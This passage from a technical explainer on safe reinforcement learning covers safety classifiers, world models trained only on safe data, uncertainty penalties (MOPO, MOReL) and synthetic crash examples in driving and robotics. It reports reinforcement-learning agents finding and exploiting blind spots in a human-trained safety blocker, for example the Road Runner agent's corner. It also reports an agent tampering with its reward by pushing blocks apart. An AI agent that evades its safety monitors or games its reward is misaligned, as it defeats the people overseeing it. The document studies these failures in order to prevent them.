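
The Pong classifier's task was easier because the forbidden strip is always at the bottom of the screen and there are few unusual ways to enter it. In Road Runner, the agent can die in many ways and gets a lasting reward for finding one that the classifier misses.

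### Why training finds the errors

An agent can learn to exploit a classifier's mistakes without knowing that the classifier exists. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to die that would earn points, the agent tries them equally often, and the classifier misses one. At first, only 0.1 percent of attempts get past the classifier. But the 999 recognized attempts bring a penalty and the missed one brings points, so each update makes the missed one more probable relative to the others. Once its logit is 7 higher than theirs, it accounts for 52 percent of attempts. The classifier and its accuracy on the original data haven't changed. Saunders and colleagues say the agent performs a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

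Choosing among candidate actions has a similar effect without further training. An agent that takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk, like Bharadhwaj and colleagues', tends to pick one whose risk the critic underestimates, just as the maximum in Q-learning tends to pick an overvalued action. Nakamura and colleagues' filter can compare 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds. If all of them were unsafe and the critic misclassified one in a thousand as safe, about eight would get through. Real errors cluster, so the actual number could be zero or hundreds.

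Policies that follow the critic's gradient can exploit the critic's errors even more directly, as they do with errors in a value network. In their humanoid experiments, Zhang and colleagues penalize the backup policy for deviating from recorded actions to limit this kind of extrapolation.

When the catastrophe is real, developers cannot wait for each death the critic misses to become a new labeled example. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behavior shifts, but the agent in Road Runner took 16 million frames to find its corner. At the 0.8 seconds per frame that a human needed in Pong, watching all of them would take about 150 days nonstop. A test that takes less human time is to train an agent in a simulator, reward it for getting past the critic, and label whatever it finds before anyone relies on the critic outside the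 simulator.

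## What world models predict about dangers they have not seen

A safety critic outputs a single number, the estimated risk of an action, whereas a world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and often the reward. A program can feed each predicted state back in with a new action to produce an imagined trajectory without moving the robot. If a world model trained only on safe experience predicted crashes correctly, a learner could use it to find out what the barred region contains without entering it.

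### How a learner uses a world model

The model learns by ordinary supervised prediction. For each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, training reduces the error

$$\|\hat s' - s'\|^2 + (\hat r - r)^2,$$

where $\hat s'$ and $\hat r$ are the predicted next state and reward. These targets come from the records and contain no maximum over untried actions, so the runaway growth of bootstrapped values cannot occur here. Extrapolation errors appear later, when a planner or policy asks about actions that the records lack.

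Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, use such a model to control a robot arm. An encoder compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers $z$, and the model predicts how $z$ will change. To choose an action, a planner draws many candidate sequences of $h$ actions, runs each one through the model, and scores it by

$$\hat R = \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r(z_t,a_t) + \gamma^h Q(z_h,a_h).$$

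The last term is a learned value for everything after the planned steps. The planner draws new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process before the robot acts.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other uses of world models. A policy can train on imagined trajectories and then act without the model, but it may keep habits it learned from the model's mistakes. Engineers can also use a model to test or rank policies trained elsewhere. In all these uses, a dangerous plan looks safe if the model leaves out the dangerous event.

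### The case for learning about danger from safe experience

Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn a good world model by exploring safe regions, then use it to work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. They compare this to chemists, who avoid exposure to certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. This assumes that the same laws hold in safe and dangerous regions. The learner needs some assumption of this kind, as the underdetermination argument shows.

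What a world model learns about motion sometimes carries over to new states. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) took recordings of a simulated two-legged robot running, scored them with a new reward for jumping, and trained a policy offline with a world model. The policy earned an average return of 4,017, while the best recorded trajectory earned 1,809. A four-legged robot recorded running straight ahead learned to run at a 30-degree angle. It earned 2,531, while its best recorded trajectory earned 2,312. In both tasks the robot's body, the ground and gravity stayed the same, and the new states contained no new kind of hazard.

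The analogy is also imperfect because the chemists know what related compounds do to living tissue, which means someone has recorded the harm. A learner whose records are all safe has no such evidence.

### Motion, failure and permanence

To evaluate an action that leads into the barred region, a model has to predict where the learner will move, whether the result is a failure, and whether the learner can recover from it. On the line of eleven positions, a model trained on positions 0 to 7 can learn that a step to the right adds 1. It then correctly predicts that a step right from 7 leads to 8.

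The model predicts reward separately from motion. In case A, a model that extends the reward trend predicts a reward of 8 at position 8, where the true reward is −100. The planner therefore moves into danger even when the model predicts motion perfectly.

A correct penalty for failure may not be enough either. Suppose that only position 8 is deadly, that the task continues from step to step with $\gamma = 0.99$, and that staying at 9 gives a reward of 20 per step. The model includes the correct penalty of 100 for entering 8, but wrongly predicts that the learner can move on from there. Staying at 7 forever is worth 700. Crossing to 9 appears to be worth $-100 + 0.99 \times 20/0.01 = 1{,}880$, so the planner crosses and the learner dies at 8. The penalty would have to exceed 1,280 for the planner to stay at 7. If the model predicted that failure was permanent, the penalty would not need to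 be so large, because the planner would not count the rewards at 9.

A world model trained only on safe recordings can get all of these predictions wrong. The recordings contain no collisions, so they may not show how objects move after contact. The model also has no examples of failures to learn from, so it may not recognize one. And because no recorded trajectory ends in disaster, a model can predict that every trajectory will continue and have no training error on that prediction.

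There is little evidence on permanence. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports that a world model trained on 200 simulated tasks sometimes predicted physically impossible events. In Pong, for example, it predicted that the ball would teleport back into play after a point was scored. Hansen and Wang found such predictions most often in states with little data.

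### Driving models that predict crashes away

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests models on dashcam footage of 100 real accidents. Each model received one camera frame and the path the car actually drove, but no information about how other road users would move. It then generated a short video of what would happen next, and the researchers checked each video for a collision. Vista and GEM, two leading driving models, had trained almost entirely on safe driving. A third model, NWM, had trained on both routine driving and 6,194 crash clips.

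| Share of videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | NWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real accidents, starting 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Ordinary clips from the same dashcam collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |

The outcome is mostly settled half a second before impact, so the uncertainty of long forecasts cannot explain the low figures for Vista and GEM. The second row shows that NWM had not merely learned to associate dashcam footage with crashes. But NWM had also trained on ordinary clips from that collection, with a loss that emphasizes nearby road users, so its training on crash footage may not account for the whole gap.

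Vista and GEM most often avoided the crash by making the car slow down or stop in the video, even though the instructions were for it to keep driving. In other videos, the scene froze, or the vehicle ahead kept pace so the gap never closed. Sometimes the other vehicle swerved or vanished.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a proposition that helps explain why a model might ignore its instructions. Suppose every recorded action is a function of the situation, $a = \pi(s)$. Then for any predictor $f(s,a)$ of success, another predictor, $h(s) = f(s, \pi(s))$, fits the data equally well without using the action as an input. For instance, if every recorded driver brakes behind a stopped car, a model can predict the slowing from the picture alone. If a planner then uses that model to predict what happens when the car drives on, the model still predicts that the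 car slows. The proof shows that the data cannot rule out such a predictor, but a trained network may still learn from other situations that actions matter.

The errors also affect decisions. The driving researchers filmed six trials in which a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a van, and had Vista and NWM each compare driving on with braking. Before the dummy moved, Vista correctly selected driving on in all 30 decisions, and NWM in 27. Once the dummy was crossing, NWM selected braking all 30 times and Vista only 9 times. A human drove the van throughout, so the models were only selecting between predicted videos. Each set of 30 decisions also amounts to much less than 30 independent tests, because every trial supplied five decisions from the same few seconds.

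### Robot models that predict success

Robot recordings are similarly biased because engineers mostly collect successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 world-model configurations on actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. Nine of the 12 showed the failure in fewer than half the cases, according to an automated judge that agreed with human annotators more than 85 percent of the time.

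Further training on successes could make this worse. After such training, one model with 2 billion parameters showed tasks being completed under correct actions 92 percent of the time, up from 14 percent, but it correctly predicted only 23.1 percent of failures, down from 48.7 percent. The 48.7 percent may overstate the model's original ability to predict failure, since a model that rarely shows a task succeeding will sometimes show failure for the wrong reason. But a version with 14 billion parameters predicted only 12.8 percent of failures both before and after the same training, so being bad at a task does not guarantee that a model will predict failure.

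MiraBench assumes that its altered actions fail, without carrying them out. Xu, Hu and colleagues carried out altered actions of the same types in simulated household tasks, and 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. Many of these alterations may have been mild, but the result is a reason to check that an altered action fails before labeling a prediction of success as too optimistic.

The model predicted an average value of 0.601 for the 484 verified failures and 0.603 for the corresponding successes, so its values carried almost no information about which actions would work. The official training data already contained some failures, and giving them more weight hardly helped. A few recorded failures may not be enough for a model to learn how the outcome depends on the action.

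Xu and colleagues adapted a model to a real robot arm's scene using only successful demonstrations of picking up and placing a cup. By their automatic measure, the model then predicted outcomes that looked like success for 65 of 71 action sequences that had failed on the arm. That measure probably overstates the problem. In a separate set of 15 failures, it classified 13 predictions as successes, while a majority of three human raters classified 8 that way. Even by the raters' judgment, the model predicted success for more than half of these failures.

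However, *Prophet*, the world model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), generated realistic failures after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. Its videos show a robot arm stopping short of the target or drifting away after contact. These are selected examples without a failure rate, and the model's training before fine-tuning may have included failures. Stopping short also requires no new physics, since the arm only moves less far than usual.

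Predicting other failures does require physics that successes don't show. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, found that a model learns how objects respond from failed contact and how a grasp persists from successful holding. A model trained only on recordings of successful grasps would therefore not learn part of the motion.

### A policy that did worse than its own data

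Optimization makes these errors more dangerous. A planner that compares thousands of action sequences tends to choose those the model overrates, just as the maximum in Q-learning often selects overrated actions. In one clear case, Yu and colleagues trained a policy with MBPO, a standard algorithm that starts short imagined trajectories from recorded states and learns from both the real and the imagined steps. On the task of running at an angle, the policy averaged a return of 14, while the recordings it learned from averaged 867.

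Yu and colleagues warn that such a policy can exploit regions where the model is inaccurate, and that is probably what happened here. An offline learner cannot try the overrated plan and correct the model from the result. The same is true of a learner behind a silent blocker if the plan enters the barred region.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Yu and colleagues' algorithm, MOPO, adds a penalty to this procedure. Let $u(s,a)$ be an upper bound on the distance between the model's prediction of the next state and the true distribution of next states. The policy trains inside the model on the reduced reward

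$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

The size of $\lambda$ depends on how much a wrong prediction can change the return. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, no state's value exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so an error in the next state can change the return by at most $\gamma u\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ covers the worst case at every step, so the penalized return in the model can never exceed the policy's true return. With $r_{\max} = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 9,900.

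The resulting policy $\hat\pi$ comes with a guarantee. If $\eta(\pi)$ is the true return of a policy and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty it meets in the model, then

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \max_\pi \left[\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\right].$$

MOPO therefore does about as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, and it can leave the data when the expected gain outweighs the risk. On the task of running at an angle, its penalty raised the return from 14 to 2,531. But on one Hopper dataset that mixed expert and weaker recordings, the average score was 56 without the penalty and 24 with it, although the scores without it varied widely between runs.

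In practice, nobody knows $u$. Yu and colleagues train several networks that each output a predicted next state and a standard deviation. They use the largest standard deviation as an estimate of $u$ and tune $\lambda$ by hand. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also does not account for differences between the networks' predictions. If three networks predict positions 7, 8 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate is only 0.05.

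According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), later methods of this type usually measure disagreement instead. Engineers can also apply the penalty during planning. For example, Feng and colleagues subtract $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of several value estimates at each planned step. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies that run on real robots.

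### Ending the trajectory where the model is unsure

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time as MOPO, replaces the gradual penalty with a cutoff. If the uncertainty of a transition exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the model sends the learner to an artificial state, HALT, that it can never leave:

$$s' = \begin{cases} \text{HALT} & \text{if } u(s,a) > \tau \text{ or } s = \text{HALT},\\ \text{the model's prediction} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

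Every step in HALT brings a reward of $-\kappa$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 100$, ending up there costs about 10,000.

The difference between MOReL and MOPO matters when a reward lies beyond the danger. In the example where position 8 is deadly and position 9 gives a reward of 20 per step, suppose the records cover both sides of the pit. Crossing then involves two unrecorded transitions, from 7 to 8 and from 8 to 9. If MOPO subtracts 500 for each, crossing still appears to be worth 885, compared with 700 for staying, so the learner walks into the pit. MOReL ends the imagined trajectory at the first unrecorded transition, so the reward at 9 never counts. Yu and colleagues regard MOPO's ability to take a few risky steps and return to familiar states as a potential advantage, which it is when the gap in the data is harmless.

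MOReL treats every transition unlike those in its safe data as a permanent failure, whatever motion and reward the model predicts. Like other pessimistic methods, it therefore also avoids unfamiliar transitions that are harmless.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Neither method helps if the uncertainty estimate is low in the barred region. World models can share an error, just as the value networks in an ensemble can. If every network has learned case A's trend, they all predict a reward of 8 for entering 8, so a penalty based on disagreement is zero and MOReL's cutoff never applies.

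MOPO's theorem does not contradict this, because its assumption fails here. The basic proof takes the reward function as known, but Yu and colleagues note that when the model has to learn the reward, $u$ must also bound the error in the reward. At position 8 that error is 108, and nothing in the networks' outputs indicates it.

In the driving results, the two models usually agreed on the wrong outcome. Vista predicted 9 of the 100 crashes and GEM 12, so neither predicted a collision in at least 79 of them, and an ensemble of the two would usually have predicted a safe outcome. The models sometimes differed on the details, however. In one scene with a crossing van, Vista removed the van from the picture while GEM stopped the car. Comparing the predicted images could have revealed this conflict, but comparing only the predicted outcomes would not have, because both were safe.

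Signals inside a single model can also reveal poor predictions. Hansen and Wang tested three, including how much a prediction varies when the model regenerates it from different random noise. Each signal correlated with the prediction error at a magnitude of about 0.8 across 9,000 held-out sequences, but those sequences came from tasks the model had trained on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues caution that uncertainty estimates can become less reliable when conditions change, as they do in a barred region.

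### Blocking imagined trajectories

A human's blocking decisions can supply some of the missing information. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) train several classifiers to imitate a human who blocks dangerous actions. Before the agent acts, their system, MBHI, simulates a trajectory with a learned dynamics model and estimates whether it is safe. If the trajectory reaches a catastrophe, MBHI blocks the action and a planner chooses a safer one. In several safety tasks, MBHI had fewer catastrophes and needed less data than the methods they compared it with.

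Looking ahead matters when a last-moment correction would come too late. Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that the agent could avoid just before they happened, such as entering the forbidden strip in Pong. They contrasted these with losing a point, which may result from a mistake hundreds of frames earlier. A car moving at 20 meters per second that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs four seconds and 40 meters to stop. A blocker that reacts a tenth of a second before impact cannot prevent the crash, but a model that predicts five seconds ahead could leave enough time to brake.

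This arrangement may also reduce how much the model has to extrapolate. Suppose the human has blocked the step from 7 to 8. A learner at position 3 can simulate walking to 7 using only transitions it has experienced. The classifier can then flag the proposed step into 8, so the model never has to predict what happens inside the barred region.

The protection fails if the imagined trajectory never reaches the point that the human would block. For example, if the oncoming van disappears from a driving model's predictions, the classifier has nothing to flag. If the trajectory continues past the blocking point, the classifier has to classify states that no human has labeled.

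### When safe experience is enough

It is reasonable to use a world model to avoid a danger the agent has never experienced if the training data cover the dynamics of the dangerous region and another source identifies the failures. For example, a car trained on dry, flat ground can predict its path towards a cliff edge, and a map can mark the edge, so the model needs no data on falling. But if the ground near the edge is icy, the same model may predict that the car will stop in time even though it will slide over.

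An experiment with ReSim, a driving world model (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025), suggests that both conditions matter. A separate network, trained on a simulator's penalties for collisions and other bad driving, scored the videos ReSim predicted. In 300 difficult scenes where one of two planned paths failed, the system chose the path with the higher score. When the world model had trained only on real, mostly expert driving, the choices earned 69.7 points, barely more than the 66.8 from averaging the two paths. When it had also trained on reckless driving in the simulator, they earned 74.1. Perfect choices would have earned 94.2. Being able to recognize failures helped little when the world model predicted the results of bad driving poorly.

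Engineers can test part of the first condition without entering the barred region. They can train the model on positions 0 to 5, check its predictions at 6 and 7, and reject it if they are wrong. Good predictions at 6 and 7 don't show whether the rules change at 8. Engineers have to judge that from what they know about the environment, such as whether the road surface is the same on both sides of the boundary.

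## Training on simulated, generated or described catastrophes

World models trained on safe recordings tend not to predict crashes, but engineers usually know what a crash looks like and can add examples to the training data. A synthetic catastrophe example is a dangerous case that someone has simulated, generated or described, used in training in place of a real one. It gives the learner a negative target inside the forbidden region, whereas a boundary penalty applies only at the region's edge.

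On the line of eleven positions, an engineer could add three rows of data by hand, one each for moves into positions 8, 9 and 10, with a reward of −100. A table trained on those rows would have the right value for all three. Such rows can also cover a second entrance to a region. They supply the outside information that the learner needs according to the underdetermination argument, and they are accurate only if that information is accurate.

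Nobody can list all the dangerous states in a task such as driving, so engineers have to produce examples with a simulator or a generative model, label them, mix them with ordinary data, and test the trained learner on examples it has not seen. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the learner unsafe or make it perform worse in ordinary situations.

### Labeling imagined trajectories

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, ask a person to judge behavior that never took place. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model of trajectories on recorded experience. It then searches for the imagined trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

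$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the model, $J(\tau)$ measures how useful a label for it would be, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. The person marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict these marks, and a planner uses their predictions as its reward.

ReQueST runs the search with four versions of $J$, which favor trajectories on which the networks disagree, trajectories unlike any labeled so far, those with the lowest predicted reward, and those with the highest. The search for high predicted reward exposes mistakes that a planner would otherwise exploit. In case A, a reward model that had learned the trend from positions 0 to 7 would rate position 8 above all of them, so the search would produce a trajectory that steps into 8, and the person would mark that step unsafe before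 the learner tried it.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square map without entering a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started in the goal's corner and rarely went near the trap, but during testing it started in the trap's corner. Two comparison methods collected labels only on trajectories the agent had followed. Their reward models learned about none of the unsafe states and wrongly predicted that continuing past the goal towards the far corner was good, much as linear extrapolation does in case A. Their agents entered the trap 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

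The test was easy because a program with access to the true rewards stood in for the person, and because Reddy and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, which let the search place the agent anywhere on the map, whether or not it could get there. They designed the task as a sanity check on which this setting should perform best. In a car-racing game with images, the best results came from the opposite setting, which forced every trajectory to follow the learned model. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may find unfamiliar images hard to interpret and label. An imagined trajectory may have to stray far from the data to reach the barred region, and the person may then not recognize what it shows.

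### Real people and a cliff edge

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried ReQueST with human contractors. The agent had to find and eat three apples in a simulated arena. One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the side. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena from the agent's point of view, with instructions to stay safe, and a dynamics model learned from their recordings to predict the next images. Contractors then spent another 10 hours watching clips generated by this model. For each clip, they drew a curve rating how good every moment was from −1 to 1, with negative values when the agent was close to the edge.

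An ordinary reinforcement learner fell off more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned to stay on. Training with ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Once trained, the ReQueST agent rarely fell, but it ate an average of only two apples per episode, while the ordinary learner ate all three.

The contractors sometimes fell, so the dynamics model could have learned about falling from their recordings. Rahtz and colleagues therefore removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, retrained the model and collected new curves for the clips it generated. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This is good evidence that a learner can avoid a region missing from all its real data, but the model may not have needed to predict a fall correctly, because the contractors' negative values began near the edge,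 in places that people had visited safely.

Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies to some extent on nearly unsafe states. When a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, for example, a person has almost no states to label between the cup being safe and being broken. They suggest collecting data with plastic cups, in the hope that the dynamics model will generalize to porcelain.

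The method also depends on people recognizing harm. In another version of the arena, the ordinary learner's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. It kept its reward high by pushing them apart and largely ignored the apples. People can easily label contact with a block as bad. But Rahtz and colleagues expect that future systems may find ways of tampering that people do not recognize, in which case the labels would be wrong.

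### Collisions computed from geometry

If an engineer can write down what counts as harm, a program can label the harmful cases. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) trains a network to drive by copying about 60 days of expert driving that contained no collisions. The network receives a top-down drawing of the road and predicts its car's position over the next two seconds. To create dangerous cases, the researchers moved the midpoint of recorded trajectories by up to half a meter along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the altered point. Some of the new paths hit other road users or leave the road.

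One added loss penalizes leaving the road and another penalizes collisions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\,\text{Obj}_k(x,y).$$

Here $B_k(x,y)$ is the network's predicted probability that its car will cover pixel $(x,y)$ at step $k$, $\text{Obj}_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise, and $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the drawing. If the network is certain that its car will cover 100 pixels, and a cyclist occupies 20 of them, the sum is 20. A predicted overlap is enough to produce a loss, so the training data need not include any collisions. But a network that closely copies careful drivers soon stops predicting overlaps, so without the altered paths the loss would have an effect only early in training.

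The altered paths create a problem because the network's other losses train it to copy every path in the data, including those that end in a crash. The researchers tried halving the weight of these copying losses. They also tried imitation dropout, which switches them off for a random half of the examples. Each test below consisted of 20 simulated scenarios.

| Training | Passing a parked car | Recovering from a bad position |
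|---|---|---|
| Copying only | collides in about half | never recovers |
| Altered paths added | collides in about half | recovers in half |
| Collision and road losses added | collides in about half | recovers in half |
| Copying losses at half weight | collides in about half | always recovers |
| Imitation dropout instead | collides in 10% | always recovers |

Adding dangerous paths to the training data without penalizing the danger did little to prevent collisions with the parked car. The collision rate fell only when the network was also trained with the new losses and did not have to copy every crash. The 10 percent collision rate represents two collisions in 20 scenarios, and in some scenarios the car approached too fast to steer around the obstacle. Imitation dropout also had drawbacks. In the two most extreme tests with a slow car ahead, the network tried to overtake and grazed the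 edge of the road, and it was sometimes too aggressive in other rare situations.

Prediction accuracy on ordinary recordings would have been a poor way to choose between these networks. The network trained only to copy experts predicted their paths in held-out recordings more accurately than the one trained with imitation dropout, but it drove worse.

### Mixing catastrophes with ordinary experience

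*ChauffeurNet* gives each altered path a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the network does not learn to drive erratically. On the line of eleven positions, such a weight can determine whether the learner enters position 8. Suppose a model fits one straight line to the case A rewards at positions 0 to 7 and to a single made-up row, −100 at position 8. If the made-up row has 5 percent of the weight of a real one, the fitted line rises by 0.44 per position, and the learner enters 8. At 10 percent, the fitted line falls by 0.09 per position, and the learner steps back wherever it is. Because the fitted line is straight, no weight makes the learner prefer 7 to both 6 and 8. A larger network could fit all nine rows with a curve that bends between 7 and 8.

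Added catastrophes can also make danger look more likely than it is. Suppose that in the recordings, cars in the next lane drift towards the learner's lane 1,000 times and cut in 10 times. The engineer adds 200 generated clips in which the drifting car always cuts in. Cut-ins now follow 210 of 1,200 drifts, or 17.5 percent instead of 1 percent, and a learner that brakes when the risk exceeds 10 percent will brake at every drift. Giving each generated clip a tenth of the weight of a recorded drift lowers the figure to 2.9 percent. The engineer could also generate drifts in which the car doesn't cut in.

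*World Engine* (2026) measured such side effects in a system that trains a driving network on simulated emergencies. The network first learns from ordinary recordings. The system then finds recorded scenes in which the network's planned path would hit something or leave the road, and rebuilds them as interactive 3D simulations. A generative model varies how the other road users move. The network then trains in these simulations by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behavior.

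The researchers tested the network on 288 difficult scenes from separate recordings. A run succeeded if the car got through four simulated seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The last column below shows how the network's plans scored on ordinary scenes.

| Further training on | Success in difficult scenes | Progress in difficult scenes | Ordinary planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.7% | 46.7 | 85.6 |
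| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 87.7 |
| Recordings of difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 88.5 |
| Simulated replays of difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 82.6 |
| Interactive simulations | 78.0% | 56.7 | 88.5 |
| Interactive simulations with generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 89.0 |

Training on recordings of difficult scenes improved the network's plans for such scenes but did not raise the success rate. Training on replays raised it by more than 13 points, but the car then made much less progress along its route and planned worse in ordinary traffic. Interactive simulations with generated traffic avoided both problems, which is their main advantage over replays. The two methods' success rates were 87.2 and 88.9 percent, a difference that could easily be chance with 288 scenes.

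The researchers also applied the method to Huawei's production driving system, using one generated clip for every five ordinary ones. In simulation, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5 percent, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8 percent. The second improvement may be smaller because, as *World Engine* acknowledges, its generated pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic. In ordinary scenarios, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 percent. On about 200 kilometers of road in Shanghai, the original system needed one safety intervention and the retrained one needed none, but this is too few events to compare them.

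Several rounds of training on newly found failures tended to destabilize the smaller network, which had 58 million parameters. The researchers suspect that it lacked the capacity to absorb corrections without disrupting what it had already learned.

### A filter trained on imagined failures

Synthetic catastrophes can also train a safety filter. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains one entirely inside a learned world model. The engineer supplies some initial data and a definition of which states count as failures. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each imagined step in which the state is safe and the model is confident. If either condition fails, the trajectory ends and the filter receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is −100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. An uncertain prediction therefore carries the same penalty as a failure, as it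 does in MOReL.

The filter works by ruling out part of the range of actions. In each state it outputs a vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, and permits only actions $a$ that satisfy

$$w \cdot a \ge b, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad b = (2\|u\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1.$$

For example, a cart's only action might be a push between −1 (left) and 1 (right). If $u = 0.25$, then $w = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, so the filter forbids only strong pushes to the left. If $u = 0.75$, then $b = 0.5$, so the filter permits only strong pushes to the right. The filter replaces a forbidden push with the nearest permitted one. Training discourages long vectors so that the filter forbids no more than necessary.

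Few imagined trajectories would come close to failure if they all began in ordinary states, so Eisele and colleagues start many of them from states in earlier trajectories that failed. They start many others from states in trajectories that earned high rewards, where an overcautious filter would reduce performance most. When they started every trajectory from ordinary states instead, failures in the real task became more frequent.

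Once the filter passes a test inside the model, it supervises the agent in the real environment. The data collected there reduce the model's uncertainty over a larger area, so the next filter can permit more. The engineer's definition of failure keeps the known dangers forbidden as the permitted area grows, which a purely pessimistic learner's caution would not do.

The method had at least 100 times fewer failures than three comparison methods on two simulated tasks, moving a cart while balancing a pole on it and making a two-legged robot walk. On the cart task, no training run had more than one failure, even though the agent ended up far from its initial data. On the walking task, the method earned only as much reward as an existing safe method. Eisele and colleagues suspect that the permitted area grows too slowly when states have many dimensions.

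They also state that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the model is accurate where it is confident. The filter learns to avoid the failures the engineer defined and the regions where the model's networks disagree. If the engineer overlooked a danger and all the networks make the same wrong prediction about it, the filter will train on imagined trajectories in which the agent passes through the danger unharmed.

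### A generated flood and a real one

*World Engine* can rebuild only the kinds of emergency that appear in its recordings. Generative models trained on much broader data can produce other kinds. Waymo (2026) describes a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can request a scene in words, and the simulator produces both camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Examples include a tornado, an encounter with an elephant, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

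Waymo says these simulations prepare its driving software for rare events and provide a stricter safety test. It does not specify which scenes it uses for training and which it uses only for testing.

On April 20, 2026, about two months after the announcement, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. More pictures of floods would not necessarily have helped, because the car had detected the water. Synthetic examples also have to show the right response, as the overseer's corrections did for the drone that flew between obstacles.

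Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, which amounts to a blocker. The incident is weak evidence about whether training on generated floods helps, since the software may never have trained on any. In June, Waymo began a second recall, covering up to 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Floods and construction zones are much more common than elephants on the road, so a generator's most striking scenes are a poor guide to how well it covers the hazards cars actually meet.

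Models that generate dangerous scenarios also have few real examples to train on. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had about 500 real examples of abrupt cut-ins, hard braking and similar events, and made about 10,000 more by scripting a simulated vehicle to cut in or brake. Their generator worked best when 40 to 60 percent of its dangerous training examples were real, because there were too few real examples to use alone and the simulated ones were not realistic enough. With that mix, 58.3 percent of the scenes it generated were near misses, in which a collision was less than three seconds away but never occurred.

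A rival generator, which searches for traffic behavior that causes trouble for the car, produced about as many near misses but more collisions and less realistic motion. Gong and colleagues note that real drivers generally don't try to cause crashes. A learner trained against simulated drivers that do could become needlessly timid in ordinary traffic. However, their experiments evaluate the generated scenes, not a driver trained on them.

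Developers also use generated emergencies as tests. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that GAIA-3, a world model from the British company Wayve, generates what-if emergencies for offline testing. NVIDIA argues that such tests should be interactive, because a policy's actions affect how a situation develops. But if the same generator supplies both the training and test cases, a learner can pass by adapting to the generator's mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of world-model safety that the value of a simulated test depends on how independent the simulator is of the system it evaluates. They add that realistic images can hide errors in the physics.

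### Which unseen hazards the examples cover

Synthetic examples help with a hazard they leave out only if the network treats it like the hazards they include. Suppose the line also has a deadly position at −1, which the engineer has overlooked. In case B the reward rises towards it, from 0 at position 7 to 7 at position 0. A flexible network can fit synthetic deaths at 8, 9 and 10 perfectly and still extend this trend to −1, giving it a value of 8, so the learner moves there.

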